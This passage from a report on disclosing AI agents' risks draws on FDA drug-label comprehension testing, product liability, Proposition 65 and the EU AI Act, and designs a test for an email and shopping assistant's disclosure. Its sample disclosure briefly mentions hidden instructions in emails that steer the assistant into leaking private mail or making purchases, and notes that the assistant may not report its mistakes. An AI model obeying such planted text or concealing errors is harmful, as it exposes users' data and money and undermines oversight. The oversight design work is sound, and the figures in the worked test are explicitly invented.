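In the invoice example, the consequence statement explained that the file contained raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The statement may have reduced unsafe approvals further, but the 95% interval for its effect runs from a reduction of 20 percentage points to an increase of 4.

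Even with the best prompt, people whose only job was to judge requests approved almost a quarter of the unsafe ones. That prompt also took 17 seconds longer to answer than the short description. At 100 prompts a day, this would add 28 minutes, so a full prompt is practical only if it appears rarely.

### When a missing warning reassures people

Another option is to warn only when something looks wrong. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension in which a second AI checks each chatbot answer and flags concerns such as overconfidence or flattery. The flags appear beside the answer, so they don't interrupt the conversation. Forty-five frequent chatbot users had the extension for two weeks, with the flags hidden in the first week and visible in the second.

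Afterwards, 44 of the 45 participants said the tool had made them more aware of possible harms, but their behavior barely changed. They challenged the answer, checked a claim or asked for sources in their next message after 8.7% of the hidden flags and 10.8% of the visible ones, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The study had no control group, so even a clear change might have had another cause.

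The extension flagged 43.9% of answers in the second week. When nearly half of answers carry a warning, the warning does little to single out the bad ones. Some participants were also reassured when an answer had no flag, and one felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged".

The example assistant could mislead its users in the same way. It asks before any purchase over $100, so users may assume that something has checked the smaller ones. The developer should add a sentence next to the spending limit: "Nobody checks purchases of $100 or less before the assistant pays."

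### Why sellers warn too much

Sellers keep adding warnings, even if the extra ones wear out readers' attention, partly because they can be held liable for failing to warn. After an accident, the injured person can point to a missing warning. It is much harder to show that someone overlooked the important warning because the seller had surrounded it with 30 trivial ones. Adding a line also costs the seller almost nothing, although it takes up users' attention.

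The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, treats a product as defective if a reasonable warning could have reduced a foreseeable risk and its absence made the product not reasonably safe. Courts in several states also presume that the injured person would have followed an adequate warning, which favors the plaintiff even though habituation makes the presumption doubtful.

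American law recognizes that excessive warnings have drawbacks. Sellers generally don't have to warn about obvious dangers. In *Cotton v. Buckeye Gas Products* (1988), a federal appeals court rejected a claim that a propane cylinder needed a more detailed label, partly because each added item takes readers more time and effort. But sellers can't be sure in advance which omissions a court will excuse, so a cautious lawyer still adds the extra warning.

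The EU's new Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and it covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A product's labeling and instructions help determine whether it is defective, so developers have a reason to warn. But according to the directive's preamble, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a developer whose Stop button doesn't work can't avoid liability by mentioning the fault in the documentation.

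Liability may influence the example assistant's developer less than it influences a ladder maker. The directive covers injury, property damage and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses or breaches of privacy on their own. It could apply to an agent that deletes family photographs, but usually not to one that makes a wrong purchase or misdirects a medical result. American product liability law also generally excludes purely financial losses, and courts there haven't settled when software counts as a product. Contracts and consumer protection law may still lead a developer to overwarn.

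### Proposition 65

Warnings under California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, don't separate large risks from small ones. Businesses with at least ten employees must warn people before exposing them to any of roughly 900 chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. For cancer, a business can leave out the warning if it shows that lifetime exposure would cause no more than one extra case per 100,000 people.

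Above that threshold, the wording doesn't depend on the size of the risk, so readers can't tell a product with a lifetime risk of 1 in 50,000 from one with a risk of 1 in 500. The signal word "Danger" has the same problem. In research from the 1980s, the economist W. Kip Viscusi found that consumers tended to overestimate the risk behind this wording. Others may underestimate it, because people who see the same warning in parking garages, cafés and furniture shops have good reason to stop reading it.

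The way the law is enforced encourages businesses to overuse warnings. Private citizens can sue over a missing warning and keep a quarter of the civil penalties, which can reach $2,500 a day for each violation. The business has to prove that the exposure is low enough not to need a warning, and printing one is often cheaper than testing. In 2018, a Los Angeles judge sided with a group that wanted cancer warnings on coffee, which contains acrylamide, a listed chemical. The state exempted coffee the following year because the evidence didn't show that drinking it caused cancer.

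Defenders of the law reply that it benefits even consumers who ignore the labels, because manufacturers change their products to avoid the warnings. In 2012, for example, Coca-Cola and PepsiCo had their suppliers change how they made caramel coloring so that the drinks wouldn't need a cancer warning in California.

This is a good argument for making companies disclose risks, but a weaker one for the uniform wording. A label that gave the size of the risk would also embarrass a manufacturer, and unlike the current wording, it would reward one that cut the risk from 1 in 500 to 1 in 5,000. The advantage of the existing system is a clear threshold below which a company can drop the warning. Similarly, requiring developers to publish their agents' failure rates could push them to fix failures, but putting "This agent may cause harm" on every product would not help users choose between them.

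### When a prompt is worth its cost

Each prompt has a benefit and a cost, so a developer can estimate whether it is worthwhile. A prompt pays for itself if

q × d × L > c

where q is the chance that the action is wrong, d is the chance that the user notices, L is the loss that stopping the action would prevent, and c is the cost of answering.

In the developer's tests, 3% of shopping tasks went wrong. Suppose a wrong purchase costs $100 and answering a prompt takes the user 30 seconds, which costs 25 cents at $30 an hour. If users catch 17% of the mistakes, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session, a prompt saves 51 cents on average and is worth showing. If they catch only 5%, as the testers did after 50 prompts, it saves 15 cents, which is less than the cost of answering it. The developer would have to measure its own users' catch rate, since a wrong printer cartridge is easier to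 recognize than a dangerous command.

Adding prompts can also lower d for every prompt. If the assistant asked about all 16 emails a week as well as the purchases, users would probably pay less attention to each request.

### Where each fact belongs

A fact should appear when the user makes the decision it affects. Facts that help people decide whether to use the agent, what access to give it and which limits to set belong before the first task and beside the relevant settings. Facts about a single action belong at that action, if the user can judge them and they don't come up too often. Anything that affects neither kind of decision can go in a reference document.

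For the example assistant, this gives the following arrangement:

| Fact | Decision it affects | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 mistakes a year at 20 tasks a week | Whether to use the assistant | Before the first task |
| It may send private information to the wrong person | Which documents to keep out of its reach | Before the first task and beside the access settings |
| It sends emails and spends up to $100 per purchase without asking | Which limits to set | Before the first task and beside the limits |
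| Hidden instructions can mislead it | Whether to approve emails and purchases individually | Before the first task and beside those settings |
| It mixes up contacts with the same first name | How to write this request | Under the input box, when the user types such a name |
| It may buy the wrong item if details are missing | How to write this request | Under the input box, when the user asks for a product without a size, model or quantity |
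| It is about to spend more than $100 | Whether to allow this purchase | A permission prompt |
| It has sent these emails and placed these orders | Whether to return an item or contact someone | A weekly summary |
| Number of test runs, confidence intervals, model version and technical permissions | None in everyday use | A reference document |

The line under the input box now appears only when it applies: "You have two contacts called Maria. Type the full email address." If the user's tasks resemble the test tasks, it will appear about once a week instead of 20 times. It would still appear in most of the cases where emails go to the wrong person, because six of the eight misdirected emails in the tests involved a shared first name. The user doesn't have to dismiss the line, so it takes less attention than a permission prompt.

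The permission prompt for a large purchase could read: "You asked for a desk chair under $150. The assistant is about to buy one for $180. The shop accepts returns for 14 days." It repeats the user's instruction and gives the exact action, as Hossain and colleagues recommend. It also shows whether the user can undo the purchase. Software should take the price from the order, because the AI model might describe its action wrongly.

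Button labels also need to make clear what the user is refusing. After a refusal, an agent often looks for another way to finish the task, and one interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* couldn't tell whether the alternative respected the limits they had set. If the user of the example assistant clicks "No", the assistant might buy a different chair for $95 without asking. Buttons labelled "Keep looking" and "Don't buy a chair" would let the user choose between refusing this purchase and ending the search.

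A notice that people read once also becomes false when the product changes. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that new sessions in most of its apps would by default use an automated check instead of asking users to approve each action. Users who had learned that the app always asks would expect prompts that no longer come. If the example assistant's developer changes a default or finds a much higher failure rate after an update, it should tell existing users before their next task.

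## How drug and chemical labels are tested for comprehension

The developer has now worded and placed each fact in the example assistant's disclosure, but has only predicted how users will read it. A company that wants to sell a drug without a prescription in the United States usually has to test whether ordinary people understand the label. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wants this evidence because the label may be the buyer's only source of advice.

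FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) describes how to test whether consumers understand nonprescription drug labels. The guidance is not legally binding, but companies run such a study for virtually every drug they want to move from prescription to nonprescription sale, according to FDA's 2023 briefing on the contraceptive pill Opill.

### Choosing what readers must understand

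The company starts by writing down its communication objectives, each of which is one fact that a reader must understand for the label to work. It has to name them before the study, so it can't drop the hard ones after seeing the answers.

The facts with the most serious medical consequences become primary objectives, and each gets a target comprehension rate, the share of readers who must answer correctly. For Opill, the target for the warning "Do not use if you have or ever had breast cancer" was 90%, because the hormone in the pill can make some breast tumors grow. General health advice, such as eating well, can be a secondary objective without a target.

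A company can influence the result by choosing which warnings are primary objectives. The FDA had told Opill's maker to test, as a primary objective, the warning that the pill doesn't work as emergency contraception after sex. The company made it a secondary objective with no target for comprehension, and only 76% of readers understood it.

The FDA wants label tests to include a broad mix of readers, including people with no interest in the drug, and asks for about a third to have limited literacy (a reading level of eighth grade or below). Companies have to measure literacy with a reading test, because years of schooling are a poor substitute. In the Opill study, 81% of readers with normal literacy understood the warning about emergency contraception, compared with 56% of those with limited literacy. The overall figure of 76% doesn't show that gap, and it is probably too high for the general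 public because only 26% of the readers had limited literacy.

The FDA recommends writing labels at a fourth- to fifth-grade reading level. In *The Familiar OTC Drug Facts Label*, Richardson, who runs a company that tests drug labels, analyzed the labels of drugs that had moved to nonprescription sale since 2001. The labels averaged a seventh-grade reading level, and about a quarter were at ninth grade or higher.

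### Asking questions without giving away the answers

Participants read the label at their own pace and keep it in front of them while they answer, so the study doesn't test their memory. Many questions describe an invented person. In one of the FDA's sample questions, John has diabetes and wants to take "Drug X". The interviewer asks, "Is it okay or not okay?" and then, "Why did you say that?" The second question helps show whether the participant understood the label, since someone who guessed would get the first one right half the time.

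The wording of a test question mustn't hint at the answer. If the interviewer says that Joe got a rash, stopped taking the drug and saw a doctor, and asks whether that was okay, most people will say yes. The FDA prefers to mention only the rash and ask what Joe should do.

Multiple-choice questions should include "I don't know", so that people don't have to guess. They shouldn't include "Talk to a doctor" when that is the right answer, because people who don't know the answer tend to choose it as the responsible option.

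Open questions don't fully solve this problem. Brass's *Using clinical research to inform regulatory decisions for OTC drugs* describes a study in which 504 people read a proposed label for the heartburn drug omeprazole. When asked to imagine they were taking phenytoin, a seizure medicine that the label warned about, 90% correctly said they wouldn't use omeprazole or would ask their doctor. But when a similar question asked about Prozac instead, which wasn't on the label, more than half still gave one of those answers.

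Some of those people may have understood the label, since asking a doctor about Prozac is reasonable. But the 90% must include people who would have given a cautious answer whatever the label said. Similarly, if a tester asks whether Anna should check an email before the example assistant sends it, almost everyone will say yes, including people who have learned nothing from the disclosure. A test therefore also needs questions to which the right answer is "Go ahead", because otherwise readers like Ben, who greatly overestimate the risk, will get top marks.

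Results also depend on how open answers are scored. Opill's maker reported that 93% of readers understood that they should ask a doctor before taking the pill if they had unexplained bleeding between periods. FDA reviewers read the same answers and put the figure at 86%. The gap was wider for the leaflet inside the pack, which tells women who repeatedly bleed after sex to see a doctor and keep taking the pill. The company counted 93% of answers as correct, while the FDA counted only 82% because many people hadn't mentioned continuing the pill. A developer should decide what counts as a correct answer before reading any, and ideally have someone outside the company score them.

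### When a label passes

An objective passes only if

lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for the comprehension rate > target

This rule allows for the possibility that the study recruited unusually good readers by chance. In the Opill study, 92% of 477 readers understood that they should start a new pack the day after finishing the old one. The interval ran from 89% to 94%, so the study missed this objective because the lower end was just below the 90% target.

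Opill, a birth control pill, missed 7 of its 14 primary targets. Healio's *FDA advisers unanimously support approval of over-the-counter birth control pill* (2023) reports that the FDA's outside advisers still backed nonprescription sale unanimously, and the agency approved it in July 2023. The FDA treats the thresholds as targets rather than automatic "hard stops" and weighs a miss against the drug's benefits. This is sensible when many women would otherwise use a less effective contraceptive, but it relies on a regulator to make the judgment. An AI developer that tests its own disclosure will be tempted to excuse every miss.

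### From understanding to choosing and using

The FDA warns that comprehension data "do not predict consumer behavior". Companies may therefore have to run two further kinds of study.

A self-selection study tests whether people can decide, from the label and their own circumstances, whether to use the product. FDA's *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013) suggests opening with the question "Is it okay for you to use this medication?" The interviewer takes a medical history only afterwards, because a question about diabetes would send people looking for the diabetes warning. Each participant then falls into one of four groups:

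| | The drug suits this person | The drug doesn't suit this person |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the drug | A (correct) | B (wrong) |
| Declines the drug | C (wrong) | D (correct) |

The company can calculate several rates from these numbers:

correct decisions overall = (A + D) / (A + B + C + D)

correct decisions among people who choose the drug = A / (A + B)

correct refusals among people who shouldn't take it = D / (B + D)

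The FDA often cares most about the last rate, because the people in group B are the ones the drug could harm. An agent also has a group B. A nurse whose mailbox contains patients' test results probably shouldn't connect it to the example assistant, even if the assistant would suit most other people.

In an actual-use study, people take the product home. Brass describes one for the weight-loss drug orlistat. Of 681 people, 543 said the drug was appropriate for them, 262 bought it, and 237 used it and reported back. More than 95% took it with meals, as the label instructed, and fewer than 3% exceeded the maximum dose. But fewer than half took a multivitamin as directed. One of the two participants who were taking cyclosporine, a drug that interacts with orlistat, chose to use orlistat anyway. People followed some of the instructions far better than others, so a single score for the whole label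 would have been of little use to the company.

Actual-use studies usually depend on what participants report. About a third of the participants in Opill's 24-week study gave improbable accounts of their pill-taking, and many claimed to have taken more tablets than they had received. With users' consent, an agent's developer can instead record which limits they set and which requests they approve.

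### When understanding and choice come apart

In 2007 the drug company Merck tried for the third time to get its cholesterol drug Mevacor approved for nonprescription sale. Many participants in its studies understood well what the drug was for and who shouldn't take it, according to FDAnews' *FDA Reviewers Indicate Mevacor OTC-Switch Application Not Convincing* (2007). Combining cholesterol numbers and risk factors to reach a decision was difficult. The drug was for men of at least 45 and women of at least 55 who had moderately high LDL cholesterol (130 to 170 mg/dL) and one other risk factor for heart disease.

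Merck asked more than 1,400 people to decide whether Mevacor was right for them, and about 72% decided correctly, according to The Hospitalist's *FDA Panel Rejects OTC Switch for Lovastatin*. KFF Health News' *FDA Panel Rejects Merck Statin Mevacor for OTC Status* reports that about a quarter of participants would have taken the drug although their risk of heart disease was too low for them to need it. Thirty percent of high-risk patients, who needed a doctor's supervision, would also have taken it.

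The 72% figure makes the label look more effective than it was. Of the 662 people who saw one version, 34 correctly chose the drug and 439 correctly declined it, for a total of 71.5% correct. If all 662 had declined, at least 439 (66%) would have been right, so the label improved on that result by at most about five percentage points.

The FDA's advisers voted 11 to 2 that the study hadn't shown consumers could choose correctly, and 10 to 2 against approval. One of the dissenters, Thomas Pickering, argued that the drug was very safe and that many people who needed such a drug weren't getting one. If so, some of the wrong choices would have done little harm, which is a reason to tolerate them but doesn't show that people understood when to take the drug.

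Comprehension scores can also underestimate how well the people most affected by a warning understand it. Only 84% of the general readers in the Opill study understood the breast cancer warning, and many of the others confused it with the advice to ask a doctor about other cancers. But when the company asked women who had had breast cancer whether they could take the pill themselves, 199 of 205 (97%) correctly said no. These women probably pay more attention to the warning, and may already know that they should avoid hormones. The 97% may still be too high for the public, since only 5% of these women had limited literacy.

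The bleeding warning produced the opposite result. By the FDA's count, 86% of general readers understood it. In another study, more than half of the participants who had unexplained bleeding and hadn't discussed it with a doctor wrongly said the pill was appropriate for them. The two studies used slightly different labels and the second group was small, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But the gap is large enough to show why a developer should also test whether users apply a warning correctly to themselves.

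Richardson argues that the printed label has reached its limits and that drug companies should learn from tax software, which presents one simple question at a time and calculates the result. FDA (2022) proposed letting companies add a further condition to nonprescription sale, such as completing an online questionnaire, when a label alone isn't enough. The agency adopted the rule in December 2024. Agents already have a setup screen that could do this. It could include the question "Does your mailbox contain other people's medical or financial records?" and, if the user answers yes, recommend that the assistant show every email before sending it.

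### Testing chemical labels

The United Nations' *Comprehensibility Testing Methodology* (2002) sets out a method for testing how well people understand labels under the GHS, the international system for labeling chemicals. A team at the University of Cape Town designed the method mainly for workers and consumers in developing countries. The tenth edition of the GHS, published in 2023, still includes it.

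The test begins with focus groups, which check that the words, colors and rating scales make sense to the people concerned. Interviewers then ask other participants to explain the signal words and symbols and rank them by severity. They also ask how dangerous the chemical would be to the participant and to a spouse or child, since people may judge these risks differently.

Participants then handle a chemical in a simulation lasting about 30 minutes, while observers record whether they consult the label and put on protective equipment. The labels vary in whether they include the word "Danger" and in the size of the skull and crossbones. This lets researchers measure whether a signal word changes what people do. Most of the signal-word studies described earlier measured only how hazardous a word or product seemed.

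Interviewers return after one month and after twelve months to find out what people remember. An agent's developer could use similar follow-ups to test whether users remember facts shown only before their first task, such as the $100 limit. The FDA's open-book questions are a better model for testing a permission prompt, because the prompt is on the screen when the user decides.

The method advises against recruiting university students, because earlier research had used them extensively and they don't represent the people who handle chemicals. This criticism also applies to some of the evidence on signal words, including Jensen and McCammack's ranking by college students. A software company that tests a disclosure on its own employees makes a similar mistake.

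A panel of experts agrees in advance on how to grade the answers. The grades are "correct", "partly correct", "incorrect", "doesn't know" and "critical confusion", which is for answers that are the opposite of the intended meaning and could lead to a dangerous act. For the example assistant, thinking that Stop brings back sent emails is a critical confusion, while thinking that the purchase limit is $80 is only incorrect.

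The method's individual interviews and simulation are estimated to take more than five hours per person in total, although organizers can divide them among participants. The method also has no pass mark, so it can show which of two labels works better but not whether either is good enough.

### Medicine leaflets and safety symbols

The European Union requires drug companies to consult patients about the leaflet in a medicine pack. The European Commission's 2009 guideline on readability describes a common way to do this. After a small pilot, interviewers test the leaflet in two rounds of ten people, who look up answers in it and explain them in their own words. The leaflet passes if 90% of readers can find the information and 90% of those who find it understand it.

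Together, these marks require only 81% of readers to get the right answer (0.9 × 0.9), or about 16 of 20. With so few readers, 16 correct answers give a 95% confidence interval from 56% to 94%. Even a perfect score of 20 would fail the FDA's rule at a target of 90%, because the lower limit would be 83%. Passing the European test is therefore weak evidence that the public will understand a leaflet, but the test is a cheap way to find bad sentences. It also shows whether readers can't find information or misread it once they do. A developer should move a spending limit that users can't find and reword one that they find but misread.

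To pass a comprehension test, a safety symbol needs 67% correct answers under the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard and 85% under ANSI's. ANSI also requires at least 50 participants and allows no more than 5% critical confusions. A symbol that most people understand can therefore still fail if a few take it to mean the opposite.

A sample of 50 is too small to enforce that limit strictly. Two critical confusions among 50 people would pass, even though the 95% interval for the true rate would extend to almost 14%.

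### Where the methods disagree

| | Typical number of readers | Pass mark | Dangerous misreadings |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA drug labels | 300 to 600 | Lower 95% limit above a target, often 90% | No separate limit |
| GHS chemical labels | 25 to 100 per group | None | Separate category, no limit |
| EU medicine leaflets | 20 | 90% find the answer, and 90% of those understand it | No separate limit |
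| ANSI symbols | 50 or more | 85% correct | At most 5% |

Some of these differences make sense because workers should also get training, while a woman buying the pill may have only the label. An agent's user may likewise have only the disclosure, which is a reason to apply the FDA's stricter rule to the most serious facts.

The FDA and the United Nations disagree about whether to ask people what they intend to do. In the UN's GHS interviews, interviewers ask participants who have read a chemical's label how they would use, store and dispose of it. The FDA advises against questions about intended behavior in both comprehension and self-selection studies, and wants companies to run an actual-use study if they need to know how people will behave.

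The FDA's argument is stronger when a test consists only of questions. The omeprazole study showed that people readily give cautious answers, and users of Elangovan and colleagues' browser extension reported greater awareness but barely changed their behavior. The GHS approach is easier to defend because it also includes a simulation, so researchers can compare what people say with what they do.

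For agents, intentions are also a poor measure of understanding because people who read the risk correctly can reasonably choose different precautions.

### What EU law requires for AI

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to supply instructions for use. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and robustness, the circumstances that could reduce its performance or create risks, and the measures that let people oversee it. They must also explain how to maintain the system and interpret its output. The example assistant's disclosure covers several of these subjects.

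But the instructions required by Article 13 are for deployers, meaning companies, public bodies and people who use an AI system in their work. The Act's definition excludes anyone who uses AI for a personal, non-professional activity, so the example assistant's home users would have no right to these instructions. An assistant for ordinary email and shopping probably wouldn't count as high-risk anyway.

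An amendment called the Digital Omnibus also postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as machinery. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports the new dates.

Article 50 protects home users, but it mainly requires that people know they are dealing with an AI. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, a banner with only that information had no detectable effect.

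Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires instructions to be "comprehensible to deployers", but it doesn't prescribe a comprehension test, a sample of readers or a pass mark. The Act leaves much of the technical detail to European standards, which could add a test. AI that counts as a medical device may already need testing with users under the medical device rules.

The wording of American drug law is just as vague. It requires labels that are "likely to be read and understood by the ordinary individual". The FDA turned that phrase into objectives, targets and sample questions in guidance that isn't legally binding. An AI regulator could do the same with the word "comprehensible".

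## A comprehension test for an agent disclosure, worked through

The example assistant's developer can take the test's pass rule from the FDA and its separate grade for dangerous misreadings from the United Nations. The test below is a proposal that nobody has run, and its results are invented.

### The disclosure under test

The setup screen shows this text before the first task:

> The assistant can read every email in your account, including password reset emails. Without asking you, it can send emails from your address and use your saved card to buy things for up to $100 each. There is no limit on the number of purchases. It asks you before any purchase over $100. You can press Stop to end a task, but this won't bring back emails or cancel orders it has already sent or placed. In our latest tests, 20 of 2,000 tasks went wrong. If you give the assistant 20 similar tasks a week (about 1,000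 a year), you can expect about 6 wrong purchases and 4 messages to the wrong person a year, and probably more mistakes if you use it mostly for shopping. About once every two years, one of those messages may contain something private, such as medical results. This estimate is based on one case in the 2,000 test tasks. Someone could also hide instructions in an email or web page that make the assistant send out your private emails or buy things you don't want. We have not measured how often this happens in everyday use. You can reduce this risk by choosing "Show me every email first" and setting the purchase limit to $0. The assistant won't always tell you about a mistake, so we recommend checking your sent emails and orders once a week.

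Two more lines appear under the input box only when they apply: "You have two contacts called Maria. Type the full email address" and "You haven't given a size. Name the exact product and amount."

Test readers see all of this in a working copy of the product and can look at it while they answer. The permission prompt for large purchases needs a separate test, because users see it in the middle of a task.

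### Five questions and their scoring key

The developer names five communication objectives before the test and writes one scenario question for each.

| Objective | Question | Correct answer | Critical confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does unasked | Anna asks the assistant to order a $60 lamp and email her landlord. Then she goes out. What happens next? | It buys the lamp and sends the email | Both wait for her approval |
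| What it can reach | Omar wants help with emails from his football club. His account also holds emails from his bank and his doctor. Which emails can the assistant read? | All of them | Only the club's emails |
| How often it fails | Rosa gives the assistant 10 tasks a week, similar to the developer's test tasks. About how many will go wrong in a year? | 2 to 15 (the best answer is 5) | None |
| How bad a failure can be | Karim's mailbox contains his medical results. What is the worst mistake the assistant could make with them, and what could he do afterwards? | It could send them to the wrong person, and he couldn't take them back | He could press Stop to get them back |
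| What to check | Lena has two contacts called Maria and one called Peter. She asks the assistant to send Maria her medical results and to invite Peter to lunch. She wouldn't mind if 1 in 50 lunch invitations went to the wrong person. For each message, is it okay or not okay to let the assistant choose the address? | Not okay for Maria, okay for Peter | Okay for Maria |

After each answer, the interviewer asks, "Why did you say that?" Two people who don't work for the developer grade the answers without knowing which text the reader saw.

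Lena's question is meant to catch readers who think every message needs checking. They answer correctly for Maria but not for Peter, so they fail the question. Lena's tolerance of 1 in 50 has to be stated, because some people hate sending anything to the wrong person and "not okay" would otherwise be a defensible answer for Peter too. The assistant's overall failure rate is 1 in 100, which is within that tolerance, so the answer follows from the text.

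The best answer to Rosa's question isn't on the screen, because the text gives figures for 20 tasks a week and she has 10. A reader who copies the 10, 6 or 4 from the text still passes, since all three are within a factor of two of the best answer. The developer should use the answers to "Why did you say that?" to count how many readers only copied a number.

The list leaves out hidden instructions, and the test should include a sixth question about them if the assistant's users receive a lot of email from strangers. Each added objective makes the test harder for the disclosure to pass, which gives the developer an incentive to test fewer facts, so someone outside the company should approve the list.

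### How many correct answers make a pass

Suppose the developer sets a target of 80% for each objective. That is lower than the 90% target for Opill's breast cancer warning, because the assistant's mistakes don't usually injure anyone. A developer whose agent handles patients' records should aim higher.

Under the FDA's rule, the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval has to exceed the target. With the Wilson interval, a standard method for percentages, this comes down to a simple condition for n readers and a target t:

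correct answers > n × t + 1.96 × √(n × t × (1 − t))

For 200 readers and a target of 80%, the right-hand side is 171.1. The disclosure therefore passes with 172 correct answers (a lower limit of 80.5%) and fails with 171 (79.95%). A 90% target would require 189 correct answers.

A good disclosure can still fail by bad luck. If 88.7% of all users would answer a question correctly, a sample of 200 has about a 90% chance of producing at least 172 correct answers. This chance is the test's power. But the disclosure has to pass on all five objectives, and if the five results are independent, the chance of that is

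0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

A developer with an adequate text would fail the test about 40% of the time. FDA guidance allows power as low as 80%, which would leave a 33% chance of passing on all five.

To have a 90% chance of passing all five objectives, the developer needs about 97.9% power on each, since 0.979⁵ is about 0.9. That takes about 290 readers instead of 200. With 300 readers, the pass count is 254, and the chance of passing all five is about 93%.

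These figures are somewhat too low. The same people answer all five questions, so a sample with many good readers tends to do well on every one. The true chance with 200 readers probably lies between 59% and 90%, but the developer won't know where in that range until it runs a pilot.

Rewriting a mediocre sentence is cheaper than recruiting enough readers for it to pass. If only 85% of users would answer correctly, a test with 200 readers fails about six times in ten, and the developer would need more than 600 readers for a 90% chance of passing on a single objective.

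The developer should also limit critical confusions. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 5% of users have one, it can allow at most 7 of 300 readers to have a critical confusion.

About 100 of the 300 participants should have limited literacy, and the developer should report their results separately. Those results will be rough, with an interval from 71% to 87% if 80 of the 100 answer correctly.

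### Scoring likelihood in both directions

Rosa's question also measures each reader's interpretation error. The developer should report the share of readers whose answers fall within a factor of three of the measured rate, the share above that range and the share below it, rather than average the errors. For Rosa's question, answers from 2 to 15 mistakes are within range.

Accepting answers within a factor of three is a judgment call. A narrower range would make little sense because the developer's own measurement is uncertain, with an interval from 0.6% to 1.5%. If the range were much wider, readers who expect ten times too many mistakes would pass.

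The interviewer has to insist on a number. Suppose a reader answers "rarely", and the developer converts that to a number by looking up what people usually mean by such words. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) combines several studies of human readers and puts "rare" at 7%. The developer would then record about 36 mistakes a year, a sevenfold overestimate that the reader may not have intended.

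These invented results show what the three shares can reveal:

| What readers saw | Too low (including "none") | Within a factor of three | Too high | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure (150 readers) | 34% | 28% | 26% | 12% |
| "AI can make mistakes" (150 readers) | 24% | 30% | 36% | 10% |
| Full disclosure (300 readers) | 5% | 85% | 8% | 2% |

The full disclosure passes, with 255 correct answers. The generic disclaimer mostly moved readers from expecting too little trouble to expecting too much. A developer who measured only whether readers became more worried would have called the disclaimer a success.

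### Why the test needs control groups

The FDA's guidance describes label comprehension studies as uncontrolled, meaning that everyone reads the label. Such a study can show that people know a fact after reading the label, which may be all a regulator needs, but it can't show that they learned the fact from it. If 85% of readers say that Lena should check the address for Maria, perhaps 80% would have said so without reading the label.

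American courts have the same concern about surveys. The Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a guide for judges, asks whether a survey meant to test a causal claim had an appropriate control group.

The developer should therefore assign readers at random to the three groups in the table. All three groups see the same product page, which explains that the assistant handles email and shopping. In the invented results, the full disclosure raised the share of readers within range by 57 percentage points over no disclosure, with a 95% interval from about 49 to 65.

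The generic disclaimer is the more demanding comparison because most developers would otherwise print one. Zhou and colleagues also used one, but only their other groups had extra cards to read. To avoid this imbalance, the example developer can have both control groups read a page of similar length about something harmless, such as the assistant's keyboard shortcuts.

### A simulated week of delegation

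The labels on the flattering chatbot lowered people's trust in it without clearly reducing its influence, so the developer also needs to see what readers do. In the second part of the test, new readers get an invented mailbox and 20 tasks. For each task, they either let the assistant go ahead or check its work first.

Participants should be new to the test, because anyone who had already answered the comprehension questions would know what to look for. They go through the setup screen at their own speed, as a real user would, and may skip it.

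Every check costs $1 in play money and catches any mistake. The failure rates come from the developer's tests. Readers get a real bonus that shrinks with their losses.

| Type of task (five of each) | Chance of a mistake | Cost of a mistake | Average loss if unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunch invitation to the only Peter | 0.13% | $5 | Less than 1 cent |
| Medical results to one of two Marias | 6% | $200 | $12 |
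| Order that names the exact product | 1.1% | $40 | About 40 cents |
| Order that leaves out the size | 7.5% | $40 | $3 |

The best strategy is to check the ten tasks with an average loss above $1. It costs about $12, counting the checks and the mistakes that remain, compared with $20 for checking everything and about $77 for checking nothing.

Counting how often people check would be misleading, because someone who checks ten tasks at random relies on the assistant as much as the best reader does but loses about $49 on average.

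Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these two problems in experiments where people choose between their own judgment and an AI's. They call the loss from relying too much or too little "reliance loss" and the loss from relying on the AI in the wrong cases "discrimination loss". Their method is easy to adapt to delegation.

Suppose a reader checks only the five orders without a size, for a total cost of about $67. The best use of five checks would have been on the medical results, which would have brought the total down to $22. So this reader loses $45 by checking the wrong things ($67 instead of $22) and $10 by checking too little ($22 instead of $12). The developer should tell this reader which tasks are risky, because a general appeal to be careful would address only the $10 loss.

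The score uses average losses because actual outcomes depend on luck. A reader who lets the assistant send all five sets of medical results unchecked has made a bad decision, even though there is a 73% chance that nothing goes wrong.

The developer shouldn't ask readers how well they think they did. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment with logic puzzles and estimation tasks in which some groups became more confident after relying on AI badly.

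A disclosure may also change behavior less than the developer hopes. In the delegation experiment in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026), participants could hand tasks to AI systems of varying quality. Partial information didn't significantly change how often people delegated. When many of the systems were bad, participants with full information earned more than the other groups. That is a reason to include enough risky tasks in the simulated week, since a good disclosure can't help much if nearly everything is safe to delegate.

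That experiment admitted only people who answered every question about its tutorial correctly. A developer can reasonably require readers to understand the rules of the game, but it mustn't exclude those who misunderstand the disclosure, because the test is meant to find them.

### Why a trust score isn't enough

Many researchers would instead give readers a trust questionnaire, which takes a few minutes and needs no answer key because its questions have no correct answers. But if a disclosure lowers trust from 4 to 3 on a five-point scale, the developer still doesn't know whether 3 is the right level for an assistant that fails in 1 of 100 tasks.

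*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured how appropriately people relied on AI. Raees and Papangelis argue that trust ratings don't measure this. People may trust a system because it agrees with them, or rely on one they distrust because they have no choice. But the review also found that studies still define and measure appropriate reliance in different ways.

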